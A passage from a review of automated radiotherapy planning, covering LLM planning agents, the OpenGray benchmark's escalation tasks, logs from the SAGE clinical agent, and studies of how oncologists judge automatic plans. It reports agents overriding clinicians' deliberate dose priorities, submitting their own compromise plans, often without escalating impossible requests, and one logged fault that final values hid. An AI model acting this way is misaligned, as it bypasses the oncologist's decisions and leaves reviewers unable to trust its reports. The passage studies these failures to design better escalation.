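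The quality of the plans depended on what the researchers told the model about Eclipse. One version of the prompt included typical ranges for the objectives and an explanation of how changing them affects the dose, while the other left this out.

| Average over 20 patients | Clinical plans | Agent with this guidance | Agent without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left parotid, median dose | 22.7 Gy | 19.2 Gy | 23.2 Gy |
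| Pharynx, median dose | 47.5 Gy | 39.9 Gy | 49.2 Gy |
| Spinal cord with margin, maximum dose | 44.9 Gy | 44.5 Gy | 48.9 Gy |
| Brainstem, maximum dose | 22.1 Gy | 24.6 Gy | 27.6 Gy |

The model had to account for the fact that an Eclipse objective usually must be lower than the dose the planner wants. Where a parotid overlapped the target substantially, physicians sometimes gave no numerical limit, and planners prioritised other organs. The agent spared the parotids anyway, so part of its advantage on the parotid result may come from overriding a deliberate choice by the clinicians.

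Maniscalco, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration using a multimodal TPS-integrated compound AI*, divided planning among seven agents, one of which can reject changes proposed by another. A dose prediction model supplies the starting objectives. Across 60 brain, lung and prostate cases, the automatic plans met 89.8% of the dose criteria, compared with 85.2% for the earlier clinical plans. The whole advantage came from fixed-beam treatments, where the automatic plans met 94.1% of the criteria and the clinical plans met 84.3%. The two did about equally well in treatments with a rotating beam.

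The platform always ran five rounds, and the 89.8% figure uses each patient's best round. The average in the fifth round was 86.0%, and more than half of the plans had reached their best score by the second round. Keeping the best version is sensible, since software can check the criteria. But the agents often kept changing plans they could no longer improve.

### Stopping is not the same as asking

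The agents in *RadOncGym* can end the search themselves. The main agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 599 of 600 runs, typically at the ninth of 16 permitted turns. Only 20.5% of its plans met every clinical criterion, compared with 15.0% of the expert reference plans. The agent had no way to refer a case to anyone.

On these figures, an agent that asked a clinician whenever a plan missed a goal would have referred about four of every five *RadOncGym* plans. Clinicians also accept missed goals in routine practice. In Nusrat, Luo and colleagues (2026), *Local large language model-guided optimization for prostate radiotherapy planning*, the protocol allowed no more than 1% of the rectum to receive 60 Gy, but the physician-approved plans averaged 5.1%. A useful agent therefore needs a more careful rule for escalation, one that distinguishes an ordinary compromise from a request that somebody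 needs to reconsider.

### Tasks with a known answer

*OpenGray* (Nusrat and Thind, 2026) presents a benchmark to test this. It uses public data from head and neck patients, including the matrix that converts beam intensities into doses, so anyone can recalculate the dose of a submitted plan. The evaluation covers up to six tasks for each of 30 patients.

| Task | What the planner receives | Correct decision | Patients |
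|---|---|---|---|
| Routine planning | The standard goals | Submit a plan | 30 |
| Conflicting note | A physician's note that contradicts a formal goal | Report the conflict, then submit or escalate | 30 |
| Missing structure | A dose limit for the left optic nerve, which is absent from the case | Escalate | 30 |
| Contradictory limits | At least 78 or 78.5 Gy in 99% of the target, but no more than 77 Gy anywhere in the body | Escalate | 29 |
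| Overlap contradiction | A high target dose and a low mandible dose in tissue that belongs to both | Escalate | 10 |
| Feasible control | A demanding limit, usually a tightened one for the spinal cord | Submit a plan | 25 |

For each feasible control, Nusrat and Thind had stored a plan that met every hard (mandatory) goal, found with the same optimiser and computing budget that the planners would get. A planner that escalates one of these cases is therefore wrong. For the two contradictions, by contrast, simple arithmetic proves that no such plan can exist.

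The overlap proof counts voxels. Suppose the target and the mandible share $O$ voxels, the target's goal lets at most $m$ voxels fall below the required dose, and the mandible's goal lets at most $n$ voxels exceed its limit. Each shared voxel has only one dose. If the target's minimum is higher than the mandible's maximum, every shared voxel must break one of the two goals, so the request is impossible whenever

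$$O > m + n$$

In one patient, 99% of the target had to receive at least 53.2 Gy, while the dose in the hottest 0.1 cm³ of the mandible could not exceed 47.7 Gy. The two structures shared 631 voxels. With generous rounding, the goals allowed 286 cold voxels in the target and 3 hot ones in the mandible. Even if all 286 cold voxels lay in the shared tissue, the other 345 shared voxels would need at least 53.2 Gy, and the mandible's goal permits only 3 of them to be that hot. The request exceeds what is possible by 342 voxels, however good the optimiser is. (The full proof also allows a tolerance of 0.05 Gy on each goal, which changes nothing here.)

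### What the average hid

Nusrat and Thind compared four planners. The first was a script that adjusts objectives by fixed rules. The second ran hand-written arithmetic checks before the script. In the third, a language model (GPT-5.6 Terra) reviewed the request first and either escalated it or passed it to the script. The fourth was the full agent, in which the same model carried out every step. The third and fourth planners attempted every task twice.

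The main score, decision accuracy, is the percentage of attempts with the correct decision. It leaves out routine planning and the conflicting notes.

| Task | Share of the average | Script alone | Checks, then script | Model review, then script | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing structure | 34.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Contradictory limits | 30.8% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 96.6% |
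| Overlap contradiction | 9.2% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 25% |
| Feasible control | 25.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 100% | 60.0% | 99.2% | 95.4% | 92.1% |

The full agent scored 92.1% although it escalated only 5 of its 20 attempts at overlap contradictions. The score is the mean of the patients' average task scores. Only 10 of the 30 patients had an overlap task, which was one of three or four scored tasks for each of them, so overlap tasks carried 9.2% of the weight. An agent that missed every overlap contradiction but otherwise did as well would still have scored almost 90%. If each kind of task had equal weight, the full agent would score 80.4%.

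The script's 60% is even less informative. The script could not recognise either contradiction, and it escalated missing structures only because the software rejected objectives for them.

The model did well when the problem was visible in the text. It detected that 78 Gy is more than 77 Gy, and the full agent reported the conflicting note in 59 of 60 attempts (the other failed for technical reasons). To detect the overlap, the model had to combine several numbers from the case summary. The hand-written checks used the same summary and caught nine of the ten contradictions. They missed one that exceeded the limit by only two voxels, because the summary's figures were rounded and the checks included a safety margin.

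The full agent's decisions were also inconsistent. It escalated once for each of five patients and submitted a plan on the other attempt for each of them. Larger contradictions did not reliably lead to escalation. The agent escalated once for the patient with an excess of two voxels, and never for a patient with an excess of 198.

The instructions may partly explain this result. They allowed the agent to call a request infeasible only after demonstrating the incompatibility. Otherwise, it had to submit a plan and list the unmet goals, which it did in all 15 misses. Looser instructions might have produced more correct escalations but also more false alarms.

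A smaller model, Ministral 3 8B, did worse, and its results show why the reason for an escalation matters. As the reviewer before the script, it escalated 6 of 20 overlap attempts, but none of its explanations mentioned the mandible. As the full agent, it escalated 4 of 20, again without mentioning the shared tissue. The two planners that used it also escalated 15 of 100 attempts at feasible controls, so some of its correct decisions were probably lucky.

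### A correct decision with a deficient plan

With GPT-5.6 Terra, every planner submitted every feasible control, and the benchmark counted all these decisions as correct. However, 24% of the submitted plans missed a hard goal that the stored plan had met. The near-minimum dose in the main target was up to 9.7 Gy too low. Giving the script's optimiser up to ten times as many iterations left the same six patients with the same unmet goals, so the cause was the script's choice of objectives, not a lack of computing time. If a correct decision also required a plan that met every hard goal, the full agent's score would fall to 85.7%.

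All of these plans came with a list of the goals they missed, which is better than concealing them, but so did the plans for the overlap contradictions. Across the two tasks, the full agent submitted 27 plans with unmet goals, 15 for requests that no plan could satisfy and 12 for requests that a better plan could have satisfied. The oncologist should reconsider the goals in the first group, and somebody should replan the patients in the second, but a reviewer can't tell from the list which group a plan belongs to.

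*OpenGray* uses only one head and neck dataset, two kinds of contradiction and two language models. The 25% comes from 20 attempts in ten patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 40%. Samples this small can mislead. During development, the model review escalated all 25 attempts at overlap contradictions in five other patients, but only half in the evaluation. The feasible controls did not include overlap requests that were only just possible, so the study does not show whether the planners could tell those from impossible ones.

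The optimiser ignored the limits of a real machine. None of the 540 submitted plans met the complexity limit that the dataset's reference plans had to satisfy, so some of the stored plans for the feasible controls might not be deliverable. The proofs of contradiction are unaffected, because machine limits can only rule out more plans.

### What happened in 39 runs of a clinical agent

Nusrat and Thind also examined logs from SAGE, an agent that they and their colleagues developed at Henry Ford Health in Detroit. SAGE adjusts the weights of the objectives in Eclipse. In the prostate study by Nusrat and colleagues, it always ran ten rounds. In *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning* (2025), Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues tested a version that stops earlier if the plan meets every goal. A medical physicist then accepts the plan or sends it back with a standard request to fit the high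 dose more closely to the target.

That study covered 41 patients with brain metastases. Median target coverage was 96.8% with SAGE and 96.5% with the clinical plans, and SAGE gave a lower dose to the right cochlea. The team also searched the agent's written reasoning for certain phrases and counted 457 passages in which it checked a limit in advance and 609 in which it weighed one goal against another. They proposed using this text as a record for quality assurance.

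The later logs cover 39 runs for 31 patients with one target each, planned between July and September 2026. SAGE met all five goals in 35 runs, and 28 of these needed only one dose calculation. In the other four runs, one goal failed at every attempt up to the limit of ten.

| Run | Goal that kept failing | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 27, first run | Volume of normal brain receiving 12 Gy or more | Under 10 cm³ | 11.56–12.27 cm³ |
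| Patient 27, second run | Share of the target receiving the full prescription | Over 95% | 74.7–82.4% |
| Patient 30, first run | Maximum dose in the target | Under 26.5 Gy | 27.5–28.2 Gy |
| Patient 30, second run | Maximum dose in the target | Under 26.5 Gy | 26.9–28.1 Gy |

In all 88 replies across the 39 runs, SAGE correctly identified the failing goals. But its instructions included no action for stopping or requesting a review, so it could only try again.

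SAGE's instructions for the second run of Patient 30 were to write "not feasible with priorities" if the maximum dose still failed after four attempts. The maximum dose failed ten times, but SAGE never wrote the phrase. The model had too little information to follow the instruction, because the software gave it only the last three attempts and never the attempt number. In the seventh attempt, the model considered the rule, counted the three attempts it could see, and put off the warning.

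Another fault occurred in the ninth attempt of Patient 27's first run, when the model shortened its list of seven objectives with an ellipsis and only the first objective reached Eclipse. Eclipse calculated no dose in the last two attempts, and the log repeated the values from the eighth, so someone reading only the final values would not have noticed the fault.

The logs come from one institution and four unresolved runs in two patients, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. They also don't show whether those goals were achievable. A person could have changed the beams or the objectives themselves, while SAGE could only change the weights. Patient 27's results are consistent with a conflict between sparing the brain and covering the target, but there is no proof of this like the one for the overlap tasks.

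### Building escalation into the planner

Nusrat and Thind conclude that an agent needs an explicit action for stopping and requesting review, a rule for when to use it, and the information the rule depends on. SAGE lacked the action, and where it had a rule for raising a warning, it lacked the attempt count needed to apply it. The full agent in *OpenGray* had the action and the necessary numbers but still missed most overlap contradictions, so it seems unwise to leave the decision to stop to the language model alone.

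Ordinary code can do much of this work. Ding, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology*, recommend separating fixed calculations, such as checks of dose limits, from the model that writes the explanation. They describe a plan evaluation system built this way. The model's summaries agreed with the calculated results in every end-to-end test. In a planning agent, code could compare the goals with the anatomy before planning starts and count failed attempts afterwards. The model could then explain any problem to the clinician.

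Hand-written checks catch only the conflicts that somebody anticipated, and the near-perfect score in *OpenGray* came from checks written for its two contradictions. A limit on failed attempts is cruder but more general. Every successful SAGE run met its goals within four dose calculations. A rule that escalated after four failures would have referred all four unresolved runs and interrupted none of the 35 successful ones. That threshold comes from these same logs, so a clinic would have to test it on new cases. The rule would also refer achievable cases that the agent had planned badly, which is useful as long as the agent doesn't report the goals as impossible.

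The rule should apply only to goals that clinicians have marked as mandatory, since otherwise the agent would refer most of the difficult cases. Clinicians also control the planner by deciding which goals are mandatory. Under the American guideline, a human planner who cannot meet the goals should agree on a compromise with the oncologist. An agent that submits its own compromise skips that conversation and relies on the reviewer to notice it.

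A good referral would list the conflicting goals and the best dose achieved for each, and show whether the conflict is proven or the agent has merely failed to resolve it. For the patient with 631 shared voxels, the oncologist could then decide whether to accept a higher dose in the mandible or a lower dose in part of the target.

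## How do clinicians judge automated plans?

Most automated plans are finished when they reach the oncologist, with no referral and no list of conflicting goals. Researchers usually judge whether these plans are good enough by asking clinicians, and the answers have been favourable. In several studies, oncologists would have treated patients with about nine in ten of the plans. How much weight that figure deserves depends on exactly what the researchers asked and who answered.

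### What the questions measure

The strictest common measure is the share of plans that a clinician would use unchanged. Many papers also report a looser measure that includes plans needing only minor edits. Both show how often the software produces a usable plan, but not whether a better plan was possible. In Glasgow, for example, both RapidPlan models met the clinic's limit for the left parotid on average, although one spared the gland much more.

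In a blinded comparison, a clinician chooses between two plans for the same patient without knowing who or what made them. This can reveal a difference between two acceptable plans, but a count of votes doesn't show how large the difference was. In the Massachusetts pilot of slider navigation, Müller and colleagues recorded 13 of the planning physicians' 17 preferences as slight. For one brain tumour, the physician wanted the average of the two plans, a preference that a choice between them could not record.

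How a study counts ties also affects its results. *Can automated treatment plans gain traction in the clinic?* describes a blind review of 20 cases. The automatic plan won a majority in 90% of them if "no preference" counted as a vote for automation, and in 85% if it did not.

### The Princess Margaret study

Before 2021, researchers had mostly tested learned planners on patients whose treatment was already over. In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*, McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021) also tested one on patients about to start treatment. The study included 100 men with prostate cancer at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto.

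The planning software learned from 99 earlier plans in the hospital's peer-reviewed database. UHN (2021), the hospital network that includes Princess Margaret, explains that the software compares thousands of features of a new patient's scan and contours with those of earlier patients, then infers a treatment from the most similar cases. It uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

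In both phases, treating oncologists compared an automatic plan with a human one, using the same written criteria and without knowing which was which. The first 50 patients had already finished treatment, so the oncologists' choices did not affect their care. For the other 50, the hospital delivered whichever plan the oncologist chose. The numbers of oncologists and the last row of the table come from UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022), a report of a talk by Alejandro Berlin, one of the study's leaders.

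| | Patients already treated | Patients about to start |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 50 |
| Oncologists | 7 | 9 |
| Automatic plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Automatic plan chosen | 83% | 61% |
| Automatic plan chosen when it was the better one | 92% | 71% |

Across both phases, the oncologists accepted 89% of the automatic plans and chose them over the human plans in 72% of cases. The median time for the whole planning process fell from 118 to 47 hours.

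The 22-point drop in preference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, as Hospital Healthcare reports a p-value of 0.02. But with 50 patients in each phase, the size of the drop is very uncertain, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 39 percentage points. The 61% is also uncertain, and is compatible with anything from no preference to a preference for the automatic plan in about three quarters of cases.

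### Why preference fell

In *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, Ridley quotes McIntosh and colleagues' conclusion that a change in physicians' perception and preference was "the primary cause of the observed decline". This attributes the decline mainly to the physicians rather than the plans, but does not explain why the physicians changed.

Thomas Purdie, the study's senior author, gave Borfitz (2021) a possible reason in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*: physicians went back to the kind of plan they had used before when the two plans were about equally good. This could happen even in a blinded study, because an oncologist who has approved hundreds of the hospital's plans may recognise a familiar dose distribution without a label.

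Berlin's figures only partly support this. The automatic plan was better in about 80% of cases in both phases, so choices in those cases contributed about 74 percentage points to the first phase's total (0.80 × 92) and 57 to the second's (0.80 × 71). Roughly 17 of the 22 lost points therefore came from those cases, not from ties. Purdie's explanation could still hold if the automatic plan was only slightly better in many of them.

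Berlin also raised the possibility of bias about a plan's source. The oncologists apparently tended to credit the better plan to a human when software had made it. Someone who distrusts automation and makes this mistake could choose an automatic plan while trying to avoid one.

The drop in preference for automatic plans may simply reflect the different patients and different number of oncologists in the two phases. *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation* points out that reviewers in the Princess Margaret study differed notably in how often they preferred the automatic plans. If oncologists who liked manual plans did a larger share of the reviews in the second phase, preference for automatic plans could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Comparing each oncologist's choices across the two phases would help test this.

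The dosimetrists might also have worked harder when their plans could be used to treat a real patient. If so, the automatic plan should have been better less often in the second phase, but that did not happen.

Clinicians can also still strongly prefer automated plans when their choice determines a patient's treatment. In the debate by Cardenas and colleagues, Cardenas argues for minimal human intervention and cites a prospective study by Hansen and colleagues of 30 consecutive head and neck patients. Clinicians chose blind between a manual and an automatic plan for each patient, and chose the automatic one for 29. The automatic plans lowered organ doses by 0.5 to 6.5 Gy, so the choice may often have been easy. Harms, his opponent, notes that in several other prospective studies, preference for automated plans was several percentage points lower in clinical use than in earlier testing. Consequences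 for a patient probably affect clinicians' choices most when the difference between the plans is small.

### What happened in later use

Princess Margaret kept its planner. According to UHN, the hospital was soon using it for most of its prostate patients. UroToday reports that staff later made two automatic plans for each of more than 100 patients and that oncologists selected an automatic plan about 80% of the time. That figure is hard to compare with the earlier 61%, since a second automatic plan gives the oncologist another chance to find a suitable one. By then automatic planning was also the hospital's standard practice. (McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch, the maker of RayStation, for related technology.)

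A second study at the same hospital found less enthusiasm for automated plans. Tsang, Tsui and colleagues (2024), in *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning*, enrolled 61 children and adults with brain tumours. The hospital's dosimetrists often offer the oncologist two manual plans with different priorities, such as better target coverage in one and more organ sparing in the other. For 55 patients, the oncologist therefore had two manual plans and one automatic plan to choose from, and for the other six, one of each. The treating oncologist chose without knowing which plans were automatic, and the patient was treated with the chosen plan.

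In a study by Tsang and colleagues, oncologists accepted 54 of 58 automatic plans and 103 of 110 manual ones. They preferred the automatic plan for 36.1% of patients, and automatic plans made up 34.5% of those on offer, so an automatic plan was chosen about as often as any single manual plan. Automatic plans took 46 minutes less to make on average and lowered the mean dose to the normal brain by 1 Gy. When the oncologists were asked to identify the automatic plan, about half of their guesses were correct, compared with about a third expected by chance. This difference was not statistically significant, but the blinding may have been imperfect. The study also excluded tumours that extended outside the skull, for which the model could not produce acceptable plans.

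The longest follow-up comes from *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script*, a report on three years of head and neck planning at one institution. In the validation phase, physicians preferred the automatic plan in most comparisons. The institution then analysed 1,000 consecutive patients and found that the dose advantages over manual planning persisted. This is good evidence that an automated planner can keep performing after a trial ends, but lower organ doses in routine use do not measure how often oncologists would still have preferred the automatic plan in a blind comparison.

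### One planner, many reviewers

The Radiation Planning Assistant, developed at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, is a web service for hospitals with too few specialists. It outlines targets and organs and then makes a plan, partly with knowledge-based planning in Eclipse. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning to Improve Global Access* (Court, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), 31 oncologists at 16 institutions in six countries judged its output.

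The reviewers scored plans on a five-point scale: unusable (1), major edits needed (2), minor edits needed (3), minor edits optional (4), and usable as is (5). Court and colleagues counted simple plans as acceptable if they scored at least 3, but required at least 4 for rotating-beam plans because they are harder to edit.

| Kind of plan | Usable as it stands | Usable as it stands or after minor edits |
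|---|---|---|
| Cervix, rotating beam | 99% | 100% |
| Head and neck, rotating beam | 87% | 96% |
| Cervix, four fixed beams based on bones | 81% | 93% |
| Cervix, four fixed beams based on soft tissue | 79% | 96% |
| Whole brain, shielding with the metal leaves | 67% | 99% |
| Whole brain, shielding by rotating the collimator | 51% | 79% |
| Breast cancer after mastectomy | 44% | 91% |

The last row shows that the choice of measure can change how acceptable a planner appears. A developer could truthfully describe the breast planner as 91% acceptable, although reviewers wanted to change more than half of its plans.

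Acceptance rates also depended heavily on the reviewer. One oncologist judged only 40% of the head and neck plans usable as they stood, while the others judged between 76% and 96% usable. For the whole-brain plans with a rotated collimator, the three reviewers accepted 56%, 88% and 92%, including plans that needed minor edits. These rates average to the 79% in the table, and the average would be 90% without the strictest reviewer.

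Court and colleagues had asked the reviewers to follow their own clinical practice instead of a common guideline, so such differences are not surprising. The reviewers also had no manual plan for comparison. A member of the software team hosted most of the review sessions, which may have made some reviewers more generous.

### ARCHERY

ARCHERY, probably the largest prospective study of the acceptability of automated plans, tested the same software against a common standard. It recruited more than 1,000 patients with cervical, prostate, or head and neck cancer at six public hospitals in India, Jordan, Malaysia and South Africa. Its entry in the public trial registry ISRCTN, *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence tool to automate radiotherapy treatment* (2022), gives the recruitment period as December 2023 to December 2025.

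No patient received an automatic plan as part of the ARCHERY study. Its protocol, *ARCHERY* (Aggarwal, Court and colleagues, 2023), set out two parallel processes that started from the same CT scan. Local staff outlined the patient's anatomy, made a plan in the usual way and delivered it. The software made its own contours and plan, which the local staff never saw. It still needed a clinician to outline the visible tumour by hand for cancers such as those of the head and neck, but it outlined the whole target for the prostate.

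The assessment had two parts:

1. **Contours.** Two experienced oncologists independently scored the contours from 1 to 4, and a score of 3 or 4 was acceptable. If they disagreed about acceptability, a third reviewer decided.
2. **Dose.** Software checked the plan against dose limits taken from recent clinical trials. If the plan missed a limit, two reviewers considered whether something about the case, such as a very large tumour, justified it.

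The result counted as acceptable only if it passed both parts. A plan could score 3 for dose by meeting every mandatory limit even if it missed some of the desirable ones, so an acceptable plan was not necessarily the best possible.

Aggarwal and colleagues expected 95% of the results to be acceptable. They planned for 330 patients with each cancer, enough to give a 90% chance of showing that the true rate was above 90% if it was in fact 95%. They wrote that clinicians would probably not accept a much lower rate, such as 80%.

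Ajay Aggarwal presented the first results at the annual congress of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO) on 18 May 2026, according to the programme in ESTRO's *Highlights* (2026). King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026) reports that the software planned to a high standard in more than 95% of cervical cases and 85% of prostate cases. The cervical result met the expectation, but the prostate result fell short. With about 330 patients, an 85% rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 89%, entirely below the 90% that the study was designed to exceed.

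King's College London nevertheless describes the prostate result as suitable for routine use. That may be reasonable for a hospital where patients would otherwise wait many weeks, provided someone catches the other 15%, but the standard is more lenient than the protocol's.

The 85% also combines two abilities, contouring and planning. If the prostate contours and doses were each acceptable in 92% of cases, and the failures were unrelated, about 85% would pass on both (0.92 × 0.92). Nearly perfect planning and much weaker contouring could produce the same total. The announced figures do not separate the two, so readers cannot tell from them how often the planner itself failed.

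King's College London promised the head and neck results for later in 2026, but by early December neither these nor a full paper appeared to be out. The head and neck results will be a harder test, since reviewers in Court and colleagues' study considered only 40% of the software's head and neck target contours usable without edits. The full paper should also show which patients the results apply to. In July 2025, for example, the registry entry listed metal implants in the treated area, such as artificial hips, as a reason for exclusion.

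### Human plans can fail the same test

ARCHERY's reviewers did not compare the automatic plans with the manual ones. Manual plans do not score 100% either, so the 85% result does not mean that automatic plans fall 15 points short of them. Cardenas cites a blinded review by Olanrewaju and colleagues, in which physicians from several institutions assessed automatic plans and delivered clinical plans for 50 head and neck patients. The physicians judged 88% of the automatic plans and 78% of the clinical plans usable without changes, and they preferred the automatic plan more often.

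*Learning the Dose Manifold*, the October 2026 study of LaDose, the diffusion-based dose predictor, found a far larger gap. It compared doses in 30 pairs of plans and also asked three senior oncologists and a senior physicist from three countries to rate plans. The review included one plan per patient, randomly selected from the automatic plan and the one the hospital had delivered. Each reviewer rated 20 of these 30 plans without knowing their source.

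| Result | Automatic plans | Delivered clinical plans |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable as it stands to every assigned reviewer | 14 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| At least one reviewer wanted a new plan | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| All assigned reviewers gave the same rating | 13 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

(The last row leaves out plans with only one rating.)

Only one of the clinical plans satisfied every reviewer, even though doctors had approved all 15 and patients had received them. Requiring every reviewer to accept a plan explains part of this. If three reviewers each independently accept 80% of plans as they stand, only 51% of plans satisfy all three. But the same rule applied to the automatic plans, so it cannot explain the gap between them and the clinical plans.

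Differences between hospitals may explain more of the automatic plans' advantage. The clinical plans came from several centres with their own protocols, whereas one pipeline made all the automatic plans. Reviewers saw how well each plan met a list of clinical constraints, so a plan made to its own hospital's protocol could look deficient against that list. The team calls the review a proof of concept, and with only 15 patients in each group and no patient in both, it is too small to establish how much better the automatic plans were.

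### Disagreement between reviewers

Clinicians agree more readily that a plan is acceptable than on which of two acceptable plans is better. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, Nemoto, Saito and colleagues (2025) had two oncologists judge automatic and manual plans blind. Both accepted every automatic plan. But for the eight tumours in the outer part of the lung, one preferred the automatic plan in five cases and the other in three. None of the dose measures differed significantly between the two kinds of plan, so the plans may have been practically equivalent.

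The four oncologists in the breast cancer study mentioned above were more sharply divided. They considered 90–95% of the automatic plans acceptable, but two of them almost never preferred an automatic plan and the other two often did, so an average would hide their disagreement. All four considered the automatic plan equal to or better than the manual one in only 35% of cases.

Physicians also disagree about what is wrong with a plan. Cardenas cites work by Gronberg and colleagues in which three physicians marked the organs they thought a plan should spare better. In 83% of the cases where an organ was marked, only one of the three had marked it.

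People draw opposite conclusions from this kind of disagreement. Cardenas sees it as a reason to standardise reviews with automatic checks, and the breast study also calls for education and common guidelines. But if some of the differences reflect sound judgements about individual patients, standardisation would remove those too. The ratings don't show which differences come from sound judgement and which from habit, because most of these studies did not require reviewers to state what they wanted for the patient before they saw the plans.

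A hospital considering an automated planner should therefore give little weight to a percentage from outside reviewers. It would learn more by having its own oncologists rate a few dozen plans blind, with manual plans mixed in and some plans shown twice. The repeats would show how consistent each oncologist is, and the manual plans would provide a baseline.

### Acceptability is not a patient outcome

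Patients care whether treatment controls the tumour and what harm it does, but acceptability and preference do not measure these outcomes directly. Aggarwal and colleagues chose not to collect outcomes in ARCHERY because patients would not receive the automatic plans, and because the team did not expect important differences in tumour control or side effects if a plan met its validated criteria. That expectation is plausible for large errors, since the dose limits come from clinical trials, but less convincing for smaller differences between plans that all meet the limits. Tsang and colleagues, for instance, could not determine whether the 1 Gy reduction in mean brain dose affected their patients.

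The size of the necessary trials is a good reason for relying on clinicians' ratings. Suppose a better planner reduced a serious complication from 10% of patients to 8%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two complication rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, this gives about 3,200 patients per group. Some radiation injuries also take years to appear, and by then the software would be out of date.

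Researchers have mostly compared doses. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways*, a systematic review, describes a prospective trial in which a machine-learning planner for prostate brachytherapy was non-inferior to manual planning in the dose measured at implantation and after 30 days. This is stronger evidence than a rating of a plan on a screen because it concerns the dose from seeds implanted in the patient, but it does not show the effect on cure or side effects. *Real-Time AI-Based Radiotherapy Planning for Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma* reports on a planner already in clinical use at one hospital. The study found slightly higher doses to some less critical organs, such as the inner ear and the jaw joint, and calls for long-term monitoring of tumour control, side effects and quality of life.

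None of these studies examined control by comparing plans from a steerable planner and an end-to-end planner for the same patients. The Glasgow comparison of RapidPlan with and without Eclipse's sliders came closest, but RapidPlan is not an end-to-end planner and the published comparison is of doses. AIRT's main comparison was with automatic RapidPlan plans, not clinician-steered ones.

In a useful trial, the oncologist would write down the priorities for each patient before planning began. Clinicians would use the steerable planner to pursue those priorities, and the end-to-end planner would run by itself. Reviewers who did not know which planner had made which plan could then judge both against the written priorities. The two plans might well be equally good for patients with ordinary needs. Any advantage of steering should appear in patients whose oncologist had asked for something unusual.

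## Do human adjustments improve automated plans?

A hospital that uses automated planning can still let a planner change each plan before the oncologist sees it. These changes take staff time and can make a plan worse. The first argument against them is that people plan inconsistently without automation.

### One patient, 125 plans

Nelms, Robinson and colleagues (2012), in *Variation in external beam treatment plan quality*, gave a large group of planners the same scan and contours for a prostate case, along with the exact scoring rules, which awarded points on 14 measures. Scores for the 125 qualifying plans varied widely. Because all the planners knew the rules, different opinions about priorities cannot explain the spread. The planning software, the delivery technique and the planner's education and certification made no significant difference to the score, and experience and confidence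 hardly correlated with it. Nelms and colleagues attribute the variation to a general "planner skill".

Experience seems to matter in some settings. In *Quantitative Comparison of Knowledge-Based and Manual Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapy Planning*, a study of cancer of the upper throat, an experienced dosimetrist produced a high-quality plan in less time than a junior planner. Knowledge-based planning roughly matched the experienced dosimetrist.

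In *Reducing inter- and intra-planner variability in radiotherapy plan output*, Scaggion, Fusella and colleagues tested whether automated assistance reduces variation between planners. Six staff members and a student with no relevant experience each planned 15 prostate cases, first by hand and later with RapidPlan. Each plan again received a quality score. For each patient, the researchers measured the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the planners' scores. It averaged 8.3 percentage points by hand and 4.7 with RapidPlan, a fall of 43%, which the abstract rounds to a halving. The median score also rose for 14 of the 15 patients, and the less experienced planners improved most.

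Planners worked on all 105 of the RapidPlan-assisted plans, although this result is often taken as evidence for leaving people out. They could change the objectives that RapidPlan proposed, but they could not delete them or draw extra structures to shape the dose. The plans may therefore have varied less partly because of these restrictions, and not only because of RapidPlan's predictions. The planners also always did the manual round first, so they had more practice by the time they used RapidPlan. Twelve of the assisted plans spared both the rectum and the bladder less than the same planner's manual plan did.

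### Avoidable risk in a clinical trial

Variation between planners matters only if it leaves some patients worse off. The best-known estimate, which Jafar and Jia cite, comes from Moore and colleagues' 2015 re-analysis of the prostate trial RTOG 0126, in which 9.1% of patients had plans with avoidably high complication risks. Moore and colleagues used a model to calculate these risks from the dose, so nobody observed the injuries that better plans would have prevented. However, the trial had written dose limits, and plans outside trials may well get less scrutiny.

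Jafar and Jia also cite a head and neck study in which two-year survival was 20% lower among patients with deficient plans. That figure is harder to interpret because large or awkwardly placed tumours are both harder to plan treatment for and more often fatal.

All of this evidence concerns people who plan from scratch or with a restricted tool. Someone who edits a good automatic plan has less room to spoil or improve it. Kubo, Monzen and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-planner variation in treatment-plan quality*, came closer to testing edits alone. Nine planners made 90 plans with RapidPlan and could change only the priorities, in a single optimisation. Quality still varied a lot among the beginners, so even a little freedom can bring back some of the inconsistency that automation removes.

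### The same plan before and after editing

The most direct test compares an automatic plan with the edited version for the same patient. *Evaluation of a clinically introduced deep learning model for radiotherapy treatment planning* (Bakx, van der Sangen and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison for the first 50 patients whose treatment was planned with a dose prediction model at a hospital in Eindhoven. All had cancer of the left breast, where the heart and lungs are the main organs at risk. Planners could edit any plan, even if it met the clinical goals.

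| What happened to the automatic plan | Patients |
|---|---|
| Met every goal, and the planner left it alone | 24 |
| Met every goal, and the planner edited it anyway | 13 |
| Missed a goal, and edits fixed it | 6 |
| Missed a goal, and edits reduced the heart dose but not to the limit | 1 |
| Missed a goal, and the planner made a new plan by hand | 6 |

Without edits, 74% of the automatic plans met every goal. Small edits to the failing plans raised this to 86%. Editing also helped the one patient whose heart dose stayed above the limit, lowering the mean from 3.0 to 2.5 Gy.

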